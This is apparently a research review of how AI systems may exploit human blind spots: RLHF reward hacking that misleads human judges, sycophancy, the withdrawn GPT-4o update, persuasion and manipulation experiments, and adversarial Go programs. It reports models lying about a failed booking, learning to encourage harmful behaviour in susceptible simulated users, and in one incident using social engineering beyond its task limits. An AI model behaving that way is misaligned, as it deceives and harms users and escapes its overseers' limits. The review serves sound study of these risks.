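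The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. This defence is partly reasonable, because nobody can check a 5,000-token passage thoroughly in three minutes. But those judges had other information that the reward network lacked.

The programming experiment had milder problems. The software cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment with the problems fixed or repeat any of the human evaluations.

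Their critique makes the reading results a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, since developers would normally let a model see the text it has to answer questions about. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models after training still stands. The programming result is stronger because most of the problems were complete, but it depends on a reward based on only two of the tests.

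The time limits alone can't explain the increases, because they were the same before and after training. They probably affected the size of the increases, since a reader with an hour could check every quotation, but Wen and colleagues did not try other limits. The increases don't seem to depend on rushed ratings during training. People had no time limit when they made the judgements behind the task-specific reward, and the false positive rate rose about as much with that reward as with the general one.

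### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the human evaluations with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), used an AI judge. The researchers trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite decided whether its answers were right. The model's accuracy rose to 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

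Rewarding correct answers directly produced a peak accuracy of 77.3%. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge decided, accuracy reached 74.7% and held up much better as training continued. But the critic needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured.

Similar problems can therefore arise even when the model is much newer, the questions are complete and no humans evaluate the answers. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether the solutions that fooled the judge would also fool people, so their experiment is evidence about exploiting a weaker evaluator, not about a capability that targets people.

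*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### Whether people prefer agreement

Models can also win approval through sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users instead of correcting them when they should. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people compared pairs of replies. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which one people preferred, although they also tended to prefer truthful replies.

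More recent research at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement. It used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of test items. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable reply was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

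| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Preferring agreement is not a mistake when the user is right. The best evidence of a blind spot is the 23.4-point figure for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own messages. By contrast, in Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to invalid claims of this kind.

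Experiments also found that users preferred agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Some people may therefore choose flattery because they enjoy it rather than because they mistake it for good advice.

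More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered correctly under different instructions when a simulated user kept challenging it. Its accuracy was 81.9% when it was told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when it was told to flatter the user strongly.

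In two studies of about 200 people each, participants discussed policy questions or improved emails with one of these versions or a mildly flattering one. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the default. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) likewise found that, in most conditions, replies seemed less warm once their validation became excessive. Training on approval might therefore stop increasing flattery at some point, at least when users can recognise it.

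### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight bias in ratings can become a strong tendency in a model. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the model's probabilities by the same rule the piKL planner applied to human play in Diplomacy. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability × e^(β × r), where r is the reply's learned reward and β is the strength of the training. In the usual model of ratings, if raters prefer one reply to another with probability q, the first reply's reward minus the second's is ln(q / (1 − q)).

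Suppose a user makes a mistake, and the untrained model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time, its reward is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2, higher. If they prefer it only 45% of the time, its reward is lower by the same amount. Assuming that all agreeing replies have the same reward, and so do all corrections, training has these effects:

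| Strength of training, β | Agrees with the mistake, if raters prefer agreement 55% of the time | Agrees with the mistake, if raters prefer agreement 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.5% |

The same training can therefore produce flattery or remove it, depending on a small difference in the ratings. This training has little effect if the model already almost always agrees with the user or almost always corrects them, because there are few replies of the other kind to reinforce.

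How strongly raters feel matters as well as how often they prefer agreement. If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine of ten types of comparison, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average reward difference slightly favours correction. This is because their strong dislike of the agreeing reply in the tenth type outweighs their mild preference for it in the other nine.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, then scored them with publicly available reward networks. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

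They also had a model generate several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy increased on questions where the reward was higher for agreeing with the user and decreased where it was higher for correcting them. This supports the theory. However, the 30 to 40% figure applies to questions designed to contain a user's error, not to ordinary conversations.

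Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is greatest when people rate replies to their own messages, since these raters are more likely to share the mistake. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this idea. As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of replies that agree with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would keep agreement at 20%. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's errors.

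Instructions for AI judges can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that might lead an AI judge to reward agreement. They then trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with playing them down. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

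### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

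The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment separating the effects of the changes.

Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, which did not measure sycophancy specifically, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. That response was a poor guide because the model had been shaped by the same kind of feedback.

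### Learning whom to manipulate

Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A user's messages and stored history may also reveal weaknesses particular to that user.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users sought therapy-style support, and some wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Although the model had already been trained to be safe, within a few rounds it learned to give this encouragement to users who rewarded it.

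In a more realistic version, only some users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It could also learn to do this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

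Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

In another setting, the model tried to make a booking, but the system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, a lie that exploited the user's lack of information rather than a human blind spot. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying about the booking and instead nudged users to reconsider their travel plans.

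Targeting susceptible users comes closer to a human-targeted capability, but language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues decided what would please them. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users who reward harmful behaviour, but not how common such users are among people or whether a model could identify them as easily from real conversations.

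### Unreliable ratings and the effect of length

People may not remember which reply they preferred. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI replies and explain their choices. Four times per person, Wu presented the rejected reply as the chosen one when asking for the explanation. People failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person praised a swapped reply for giving "specific and accurate information", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

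The swap happened after people had chosen, so the result mainly casts doubt on the reasons they gave. Someone can choose well between two unfamiliar texts and still forget which one they picked. But participants also agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the preferences may have been weak to begin with.

Wu then reversed some of a reward network's training labels at random to test how errors in the ratings affect it. Reversing 10% lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, so developers might not notice such errors. With half of the labels reversed, the data contained no information about which reply people preferred, yet the network still tended to give longer replies higher scores. The correlation between length and reward was 0.39, compared with 0.16 when the network was trained on the original labels.

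Preferring longer replies can be reasonable, since they may contain more useful information. But Wen and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a reward learned from votes on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites led a model to write longer answers of lower quality.

Style can also affect public rankings. Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into Elo ratings, which companies use to advertise their models. The figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues imply that when a user made a claim and one reply was more agreeable than the other, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time. A model that won 59% of all its comparisons would lead by about 60 Elo points. The effect on an actual ranking would be smaller, because many conversations contain no claim, and when users did make one, the two replies were equally agreeable about half the time. Some of the more agreeable replies were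 probably also better.

Replacing human raters with AI judges changes which weaknesses a model can exploit. When Wu calmly but falsely told fifteen language models that they had preferred the reply they rejected, nine of them almost always objected. But when Wu described their choice correctly and pressured them to change it, the typical model did so 91% of the time.

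## Language models tuned to persuade

Training on approval can make a model misleading without anyone intending it. Other models are explicitly asked to change people's minds, and researchers have trained some of them to do it. Such a model might succeed by giving people better reasons than a human would, or by exploiting weaknesses in how they think. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them.

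The ability to make a good argument is a general competence, because a good argument would also convince a careful listener with plenty of time. As with lies in Diplomacy, deception exploits a human blind spot only if people believe it despite having enough information to doubt it.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation.

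Each model followed one of eight instructions. Several came from persuasion research, such as instructions to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or draw out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing). Another was to focus on facts and evidence, and the most basic was only to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers also tried two kinds of persuasion training. In one, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the other, a second network learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This second network is a human model, like the networks that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on people's choices, but it predicts changes of opinion.

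| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.3, possibly chance |

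Among commercial models, size had no reliable effect on persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI trained them differently after the initial stage. That difference is larger than the predicted gain from using a hundred times more computation. Persuasion training also raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. This matched the older version of GPT-4o, so a group with few resources could build a persuasive model.

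The instructions based on psychology were not especially effective. Telling the model to use moral appeals or deep canvassing was less effective than simply telling it to be persuasive, although the model might have used those techniques badly.

The predictive network is better evidence, because no one specified in advance which tactics should work. In the open models, the replies it selected added about one factual claim per conversation. It may have favoured other features too, and it could select only from replies the model had already written, which excluded any tactic the model hadn't used.

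### More claims, less accuracy

The number of factual claims predicted much of the difference in persuasion between conditions. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. Choosing replies by their predicted persuasiveness also slightly lowered the open models' accuracy.

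The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by 15.9 points. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. Their conversations therefore contained roughly three times as many true claims as usual and seven times as many false ones.

The models may have made more false claims because they made so many claims overall. Telling one model to invent information made it no more persuasive, but the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little for a good test. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. False claims therefore seem to have been no more persuasive than true ones, though they may have been equally persuasive.

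### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with several groups of people. One group consisted of 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, received pay for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group consisted of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or a program.

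| Persuader | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool that showed them how the AI worked and what it would have said in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance.

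Limiting the AI's length and speed worked better. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Listeners' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how well it understood them.

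This is good evidence that the AI's lead came from how much it could write, not from understanding human psychology better than expert persuaders do. It doesn't prove that the claims themselves made the difference, because a shorter message also leaves less room for answering objections.

The AI did even better at raising money. After a conversation with it or with one of 18 canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI had been told to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. People rated it higher than the canvassers on every technique, including those that don't depend on facts, such as helping them plan how to act. Because the AI scored higher on all of them, the ratings may mostly reflect a general feeling of having been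 convinced.

Most of the change in opinions did not last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be due to chance. The effect on donations was also undetectable when people received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

### Whether a flood of claims exploits a blind spot

Giving someone more true and relevant facts can be a legitimate way to change their mind. Making more claims also raises the chance that one answers the listener's particular doubt. Either effect would work on a careful listener. Hackenburg and colleagues could not separate these effects from a third possibility, that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

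The number of supporting claims a speaker offers is better evidence of correctness when the speaker is human. Suppose a person can find twenty supporting claims for 60% of correct positions but only 20% of incorrect ones. If both sides of a question seem equally likely, hearing twenty claims for one side should raise a listener's confidence in it to 75%. A language model might find twenty claims for 95% of positions, correct or not. The listener's confidence should then stay at 50% unless the claims themselves are convincing. A listener who raised it to 75% anyway, as they would for a person, would be overconfident in whichever side the model argued.

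Some evidence suggests that listeners make errors of this kind. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether listeners thought it had lied (0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI's lead over people was also smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0).

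The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims meant about one every 23 seconds, too fast for people to look them up. Failing to check them was therefore not necessarily a mistake. Kenton and colleagues' AI judge also favoured long criticisms, so being swayed by volume isn't a uniquely human weakness.

The durability results are only weak evidence against the idea that the AI merely overwhelmed people, because both the AI's effect and the human persuaders' effect were close to zero by the later measurement. Opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, yet the AI retained at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. The AI's many claims probably persuade people partly through real skill with information and partly through a weakness that many evaluators share, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

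### Arguing people into conspiracy theories and out of them

If models persuade by giving people good evidence, they should be more persuasive when arguing for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for it or against it. A fact-checking program rated about 91% of the theories as false.

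| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models were on average about as good at promoting the theories as at opposing them, except when they had to be accurate. GPT-5.2 was also an exception, because it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. The other three models in that experiment complied at least 88% of the time.

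The instruction to be accurate is the most informative part of the research because it removed most of the invented evidence, which people had little chance to check. The instruction cut the effect of arguing for the theories by about two thirds, partly because the model sometimes argued against them. But when the model did argue for them as the researchers asked, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect.

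It did this by paltering, for example by stating suggestive facts without their context. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little wrong. A careful listener could remember that an advocate chooses which facts to mention, but might not know what was missing.

Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. People also believed the theory less than they had at the start after they learned that the model had misled them and had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. This correction came immediately, so it is only weak evidence about correcting beliefs that people have held for months.

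People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When a model argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When a model argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, whichever model was used, and the increases could have been due to chance. Some people may have kept doubts that their belief ratings didn't show, or worried about their reputation.

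The method can also help with newer theories. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) applied it to theories that were still developing.

### Influence that people don't notice

In all these experiments, people talked with a model that argued openly. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. A third used only the ordinary chatbot.

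Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the full scale, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, about eleven times the 0.034 for covert persuasion.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla explain the result by noting that chatbots can't force people into a persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. The comparison doesn't show whether a hidden argument works less well than an open one of the same length, because people in the covert group may have heard far fewer arguments. Still, one might expect covert persuasion to have done better if models' main strength were getting past people's awareness.

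Other research suggests that hiding the intent to persuade does make a chatbot more persuasive once a conversation is under way. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on all 60 UK policy positions tested, by an estimated 2 points or more. A reasonable listener would discount facts chosen by an advocate, so people who weren't told may have treated the chatbot as more neutral than it was.

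Beliefs about AI can also make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. The same kind of model was arguing in both conditions, so the extra persuasion came from how people treated the speaker.

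Conversations have also had smaller effects in elections than on policy issues. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, Lin and colleagues moved US voters nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale with conversations of about six minutes, still much more than video advertisements usually achieve. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots no more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models outperformed campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

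Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguished getting people to receive a message from getting them to accept it. The experiments with paid participants mostly measure acceptance. Difficulty reaching people could explain why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world despite the strong experimental results.

### Models told to manipulate

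Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for manipulation directly in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included buying a product that didn't exist and responding to a conflict with self-blame.

People discussed the options with one of three assistants. The first tried to help them. The second had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. The third had the same kind of aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and urgency. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

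| Decision | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Personal conflicts | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The summary of the research gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the helpful assistant and 62.3% with the hidden aim, but the difference is large either way. Some of it came from the loss of good advice, since 31.7% of purchase decisions switched to the best option with the helpful assistant, compared with about 5% with the other two assistants.

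The tactics on the list are the clearest candidates for exploiting human blind spots, yet they did not increase the number of harmful choices. One explanation is that people mostly trusted the assistant, which would make them vulnerable to any adviser with a hidden aim. But the second assistant, which had only the hidden aim, could have used similar tactics without the list. The list may also have made the manipulation easier to notice, which could have offset any persuasive effect of the tactics. In the purchase decisions, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only the aim.

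Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase decisions, 87% said so when the assistant had only a hidden aim, compared with 98% for the genuinely helpful one. User satisfaction would therefore be a poor way to detect this kind of manipulation. Since the decisions were imaginary, people may have taken less care than they would with their own money.

Models can also manipulate people without being instructed to. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident from that summer in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond the limits of its task. It used social engineering (manipulating people to get around security) to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

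### Tailoring persuasion to the listener

Rock-paper-scissors programs that adapted to individual players did much better than a strategy aimed at people in general, but persuasive models have gained much less from information about their listeners. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a person's initial opinion and reasons for it. Others also learned from personal details such as age, education and political party, or used a network with this information to choose their replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, about 5% of the typical effect, and no method added more than 1 point.

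*Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no evidence that tailored messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one. It found no large benefit from interaction either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52% more persuasive than written messages. Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments, so their estimate is more precise.

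These results are hard to reconcile with decades of psychological research reporting that messages work better when they match a person's values, identity or personality. Part of the explanation may be that the model already tailors every conversation by answering the listener's objections, so a profile supplied beforehand adds less. But that can't explain why tailoring also did little for the written messages that Argyle and colleagues tested.

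The rock-paper-scissors programs could also learn from hundreds of rounds with the same player, whereas a person's profile contains no record of which arguments have changed their mind. A chatbot with a long memory could build such a record, and we can infer little about how useful it would be from the small effect of demographic details.

Choosing whom to persuade may matter more than changing the message. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues estimated how much people's belief in a conspiracy theory would differ depending on whether a model argued for it or against it. The difference was 39.1 points for the most easily moved quarter of participants and 17.5 points for the least easily moved quarter. People who trusted AI were easier to move in both directions, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Political identification made no reliable difference.

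Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to harmful purchases, although they tested many traits on a small sample. An operator who knew users' traits could target those most likely to be persuaded, as Williams and colleagues' model learned to do with simulated users.

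## How to tell targeting from skill

To separate skill from targeting, researchers have to vary something, such as the opponent, the time people have, or part of the system. They can also check the system's choices against an objective standard. Each method can mislead, and none works in every case.

### Changing the opponent

A transfer test runs two systems against people and against opponents without human weaknesses, then checks whether the Elo gap between the systems is the same in both cases. If a single number described strength, the gap would be the same whoever they played.

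Suppose, as an invented example, that system A scores 70% against a group of people and 60% against a chess engine. System B scores 85% against the same people and 30% against the same engine. A score of p corresponds to a rating lead of

400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

| | Against people | Against the engine |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 70%, a lead of 147 | 60%, a lead of 70 |
| System B | 85%, a lead of 301 | 30%, a deficit of 147 |
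| B compared with A | 154 better | 217 worse |

The two comparisons disagree by about 371 points, so no pair of ratings for A and B can explain both.

Chance can also produce a mismatch. With 100 games in each of the four pairings and no draws, the standard error would be about 80 points, so a mismatch of 371 points would be convincing. With 20 games in each, the standard error would be about 180 points. Detecting a mismatch of only 50 points would take roughly a thousand games per pairing, which is far more than most researchers can arrange with people; Leela's rook-odds bot, for example, played 31 games in Jerusalem.

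### Ranking and cycles

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact condition for Elo ratings to explain every result. For any three players X, Y and Z, the leads of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X must add up to zero. In rock-paper-scissors, all three leads are positive, so their sum can't be zero.

When the condition fails, the results split into a ranking part, which ratings can account for, and a cyclic part, which they can't. Suppose a bot leads people by 300 points, an engine leads people by 180, and the engine leads the bot by 150. Adding the leads around the loop, from bot to people to engine and back to the bot, gives 300 − 180 + 150 = 270. Each player's rating is its average lead over everyone in the table, counting zero against itself, so the bot gets 50, people −160 and the engine 110.

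| | Actual lead | Lead the ratings predict | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot over people | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| People over engine | −180 | −270 | 90 |
| Engine over bot | 150 | 60 | 90 |

From the ratings alone, the bot should score 77% against people. The cyclic part raises this to 85%.

The calculation spreads the 270 points evenly round the loop, so it doesn't show where they came from. The bot may exploit people, but the results would look the same if the engine exploited a flaw in the bot, or if people were unusually good at playing the engine. Adding several engines of different designs would help. If the bot did badly against only one of them, that engine, rather than people, would probably be the exception.

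Hamilton and colleagues note that any table of leads splits in only one way into a ranking part and a cyclic part. Ten players have 45 pairings. The ranking part takes nine numbers, since only rating differences matter, and the cyclic part can take up to 36 more. A rating list can therefore omit much of the information about who beats whom.

Results can have a cyclic part even when the players don't beat each other in a circle. In the example, the engine beats the bot and both beat people, which is a clear ranking. Results like these may just mean that Elo's scale suits the game badly, a problem Bertrand and colleagues addressed by giving each player more than one number. Systems A and B are a stronger case because B does better than A against people and worse against the engine, and no change of scale can remove that reversal.

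Balduzzi and colleagues describe a real cycle in Go. A version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version with a policy network, which proposes moves, in 70% of games. The policy version always beat a program called Zen, but Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings for eight programs picked the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues then gave each program two extra numbers, x and y, and predicted results from

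rating of i − rating of j + (xᵢ × yⱼ − yᵢ × xⱼ)

This method predicted the winner correctly in all three pairings and cut the overall prediction error for the eight programs by more than half. None of the programs had trained specifically to exploit another, so a cycle does not prove targeting.

How surprising a cycle is depends on how skilled the players are. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles are common at middling skill, where many styles of play have different strengths and weaknesses, and rare among the strongest and weakest strategies. They found this pattern in nine games, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in games between people on two chess sites. Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but the proof relies on strategies nobody would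 play, which signal through their early moves, recognise one another, and then win or lose accordingly.

A cycle among average players is weak evidence that one of them has found a special weakness in another, but a cycle that includes one of the world's strongest programs needs more explanation.

### Go programs that beat KataGo and lose to amateurs

In the clearest cycle of this kind, the target is a machine. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program. The adversaries played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from their own moves, so that they wouldn't learn to imitate it. They looked ahead by using KataGo's network to predict its replies. They started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as they began to win.

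One adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the adversary was ahead when the game ended under the scoring rules KataGo used. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained another adversary. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a group of stones that looped back on itself, then captured the group. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

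The adversary scores 97% against KataGo, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, but it loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues treat this combination as the sign that it is exploiting a weakness in KataGo. If it had also beaten the players KataGo beats, they would have hesitated to call its method an attack, since it might have been a stronger Go program.

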